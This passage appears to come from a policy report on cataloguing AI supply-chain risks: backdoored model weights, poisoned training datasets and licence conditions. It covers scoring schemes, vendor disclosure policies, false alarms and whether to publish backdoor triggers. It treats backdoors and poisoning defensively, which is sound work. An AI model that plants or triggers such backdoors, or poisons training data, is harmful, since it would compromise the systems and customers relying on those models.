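Fazelnia and colleagues recognise several of these problems. They point out that a compromised model may make worse decisions without causing any direct loss that CVSS measures, and they suggest new measures, such as susceptibility to poisoning. They also want analysts to update scores as models change. This would help with a hosted model that its developer keeps retraining. A weights file with a fixed hash doesn't change, though people's knowledge and use of it do. Their sample entry has a score of 9.0 out of 10, but they say a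 reliable scoring method needs further research.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards reducing risk to a single number. It sorts failures from more than 1,200 AI incidents into 29 groups. Its score starts with likelihood multiplied by impact, transformed so that severe risks count for more. It then adjusts for context, governance, technical exposure, the place of deployment and the risk that remains after safeguards. Repeated simulations with varying inputs show how uncertain the result is.

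A company could use this to compare the risks of its own systems, because it knows where it uses them. A public catalogue would have more trouble, because nobody knows how likely an attacker is to use the backdoor in C, and the research group can't know what safeguards each user of D has. Simulations can show how much the score depends on a guess, but they can't replace the missing data.

It would be more honest to give a few separate facts for each risk:

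- For tampering, the record could give the measured success rate, the worst behaviour observed and whether the trigger is public. For C, 20 successes in 100 tests mean that the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%. Krawczyk and colleagues describe a seven-level impact scale, from normal operation to full control by the attacker, that could cover the behaviour.
- For poisoning, it could give the number of planted documents, their share of the dataset and the furthest stage at which somebody has confirmed the problem: in the dataset, in the filtered training data, or in a trained model's behaviour.
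- For a licence, it could give the restricted uses, the countries concerned and the stage of any dispute. An unnoticed condition is less urgent than a written complaint from the owner, and a complaint is less urgent than a court order.

Organisations could still use these facts to set their own priorities. A bank whose customers use C might act immediately on a 13% success rate, while a researcher who runs C on an isolated computer might keep it to study the backdoor.

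### One catalogue or several

A single catalogue would be simpler for users, because the company could look up the hash of D once and find both the poisoning and the licence condition. The catalogue's staff would also notice that EX-2 and EX-3 concern the same dataset, and that removing one website's text might solve both problems.

The three kinds of entry need different people and different procedures. A security analyst can rerun a trigger test but may not be able to interpret a Creative Commons licence. A warning about a malicious file should appear within hours, while a dispute over a licence can take years. The consequences for the people named also differ. A research group might accept an entry about its licence label but object strongly to appearing in a list of malicious components.

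A combined catalogue could also become a bottleneck. The NVD already has more software flaws than its staff can process. If licence questions joined the same queue, staff would nearly always put attacks in progress ahead of them.

Separate catalogues seem better than a single one, provided they share a format and a way of identifying artefacts. A scanner could then send the same hash to all of them and combine the results. OpenSSF's malicious-package reports already work much like this within OSV. A CNA that issued a CVE record for the altered copy of B could link it to the fuller record in the AI catalogue. The licence audits could supply the first entries for the licence catalogue.

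If two catalogues identified D in different ways, a scanner might find the poisoning and miss the licence. Their maintainers would have to agree on identifiers before publishing many entries, especially for datasets that consist of web addresses. Fazelnia's proposal would create a new database with its own numbering, so it would need links to other catalogues from the beginning.

### Which reports AI vendors accept

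A catalogue also depends on people being able to report problems. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, using data up to August 2025. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of them (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

Most policies that mentioned data poisoning put it in scope (six in, one out). The same was true of supply-chain problems (four in, one out) and attacks on system integrity (five in, one out). Most policies that mentioned jailbreaks (three in, eight out) or hallucinations (one in, six out) excluded them. Vendors that had considered poisoning were therefore mostly willing to accept reports of it, but those six are only about 2% of the 264 vendors.

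A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. Piao and colleagues found that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy but had fixed a vulnerability that involved prompt injection. In general, vendors were most likely to accept reports that described a familiar security failure, such as access to another customer's data. Someone who found the backdoor in C would probably do better to report "C reveals other customers' letters" than "C may contain tampered weights".

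Vendors also excluded problems when nobody could reproduce them consistently or show that they caused enough harm. The evidence field in EX-1 would address both objections. EX-2 would probably not show enough harm until somebody found an effect in a trained model. The study has no category for dataset licences, which is unsurprising because the policies it covers are about security.

The sample came from lists of commercial products, so it is weak evidence about groups that only publish datasets. Even with commercial products, a reporter may not know whom to contact. A customer who noticed C's strange behaviour would tell the company, which might not realise that the fault came from B. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward such reports to the model's developer or disclose which models they use. Forwarding would help only if the company knew that its copy of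 B hadn't come from the laboratory, so it should check the hash first.

Reporters also need legal protection, because searching for a backdoor may breach a product's terms of use. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% offered some protection for researchers acting in good faith, compared with 18% of the others.

### Noise, secrecy and false accusations

A catalogue that published scanner alerts as entries could easily fill up with false alarms, which would make it almost useless. If 100 of a million models on a hub had backdoors, a scanner that caught all 100 but also flagged 1% of the clean models would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct.

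Requiring a test that somebody else can repeat would remove most of these errors. The test should include a comparison with a clean model, as in EX-1. Cattell and colleagues add that machine learning models normally make isolated mistakes, so a report has to show a pattern or a reliable way to cause the failure. However, this requirement would keep real backdoors off the list while their triggers were unknown. Reviewers could keep suspected backdoors in a private queue and invite the publisher to help with further tests.

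*Publishing a trigger would help attackers.* Anyone who read it could use the backdoor against every copy of the model still in service. Most users don't need the trigger, since a company with the altered copy of B can delete it as soon as the catalogue publishes the copy's hash. Only people with derived models need it, to test whether the trigger still works in them. The catalogue could give it to them privately and publish it later. Cattell and colleagues mention a case in which researchers privately reported a flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI and published it after 90 days, the usual period in software security.

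The investigators could not safely publish a plain hash of the trigger as proof that they had found it. If the trigger were only two tokens long, an ordinary graphics processor could find it within seconds by hashing every possibility. The investigators could instead hash the trigger together with a long random number and keep both secret until they disclose the trigger.

An entry could wrongly implicate an honest publisher, such as a laboratory that unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The record should describe the file and its behaviour, and mention intent only if there is separate evidence of it. It should also include space for the publisher's reply. Cattell and colleagues criticise AVID and the AI Incident Database for giving vendors no way to respond.

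An independent panel could decide disputes, but an attacker shouldn't be able to keep a warning offline by objecting to it. The catalogue could publish the bare facts immediately, mark the entry as disputed and let the panel decide the rest. If the panel rejects the evidence, the catalogue should withdraw the entry but keep its identifier and the reason for withdrawal visible. Otherwise, scanners that have already copied the warning might continue to raise it.

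### Legal opinions

A licence catalogue could end up giving legal advice. LG's dataset grades, for example, depend partly on its own view of the law. A company might reasonably want such a grade from its own lawyer, but labelling D "unlawful for commercial use" in a public database would mean taking a position on a question that courts haven't settled.

EX-3 avoids this by recording what the website's licence said on a certain date, which part of D came from the website, and what label the research group used. Anyone can check these facts. The catalogue could add court rulings, with the country and the status of any appeal, and let readers decide how they apply. "Possibly affected" would then mean that the company should get advice, not that it had broken the law.

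A record that states only facts can still be wrong, because the website might have published text that belonged to somebody else or offered the research group a separate licence. The group should be able to submit that licence, and the catalogue should note when each set of terms applied. Someone could also misuse the system by reporting minor licence problems in a competitor's datasets. Requiring the same documents for every report would limit this but not prevent it.

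### Nobody has to report

The hardest problem is that even a well-designed catalogue can stay nearly empty. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the June 2026 order doesn't require AI companies to share information about their latest models. The opening section of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Joining Gold Eagle is also voluntary, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider how it will handle liability and confidentiality before they join.

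European law goes further for software. Cattell and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure process. But a duty to receive reports about a product wouldn't necessarily make a research group publish a warning about its dataset.

The incentive to report differs between the three risks. The laboratory has good reason to report a lookalike of B, because the lookalike damages the laboratory's reputation and isn't the laboratory's fault. It has much less reason to announce that B itself contains a backdoor. The research group would gain little from reporting that D was poisoned, and might lose users. The owner of the non-commercial text has a direct financial interest in publicising the licence condition, so the licence catalogue may receive more reports than the others, including poorly supported ones.

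Model hubs are probably in the best position to improve reporting. A hub stores the files, can calculate their hashes and knows which accounts uploaded them. It could publish a record whenever it removes a model for tampering, and notify everyone whose model lists the removed one as a parent. This would cover only the files it hosts and the parent links that developers declare. For datasets, a funder or large customer could make reporting a condition of its contract, which would bind research groups that no general law requires to report.
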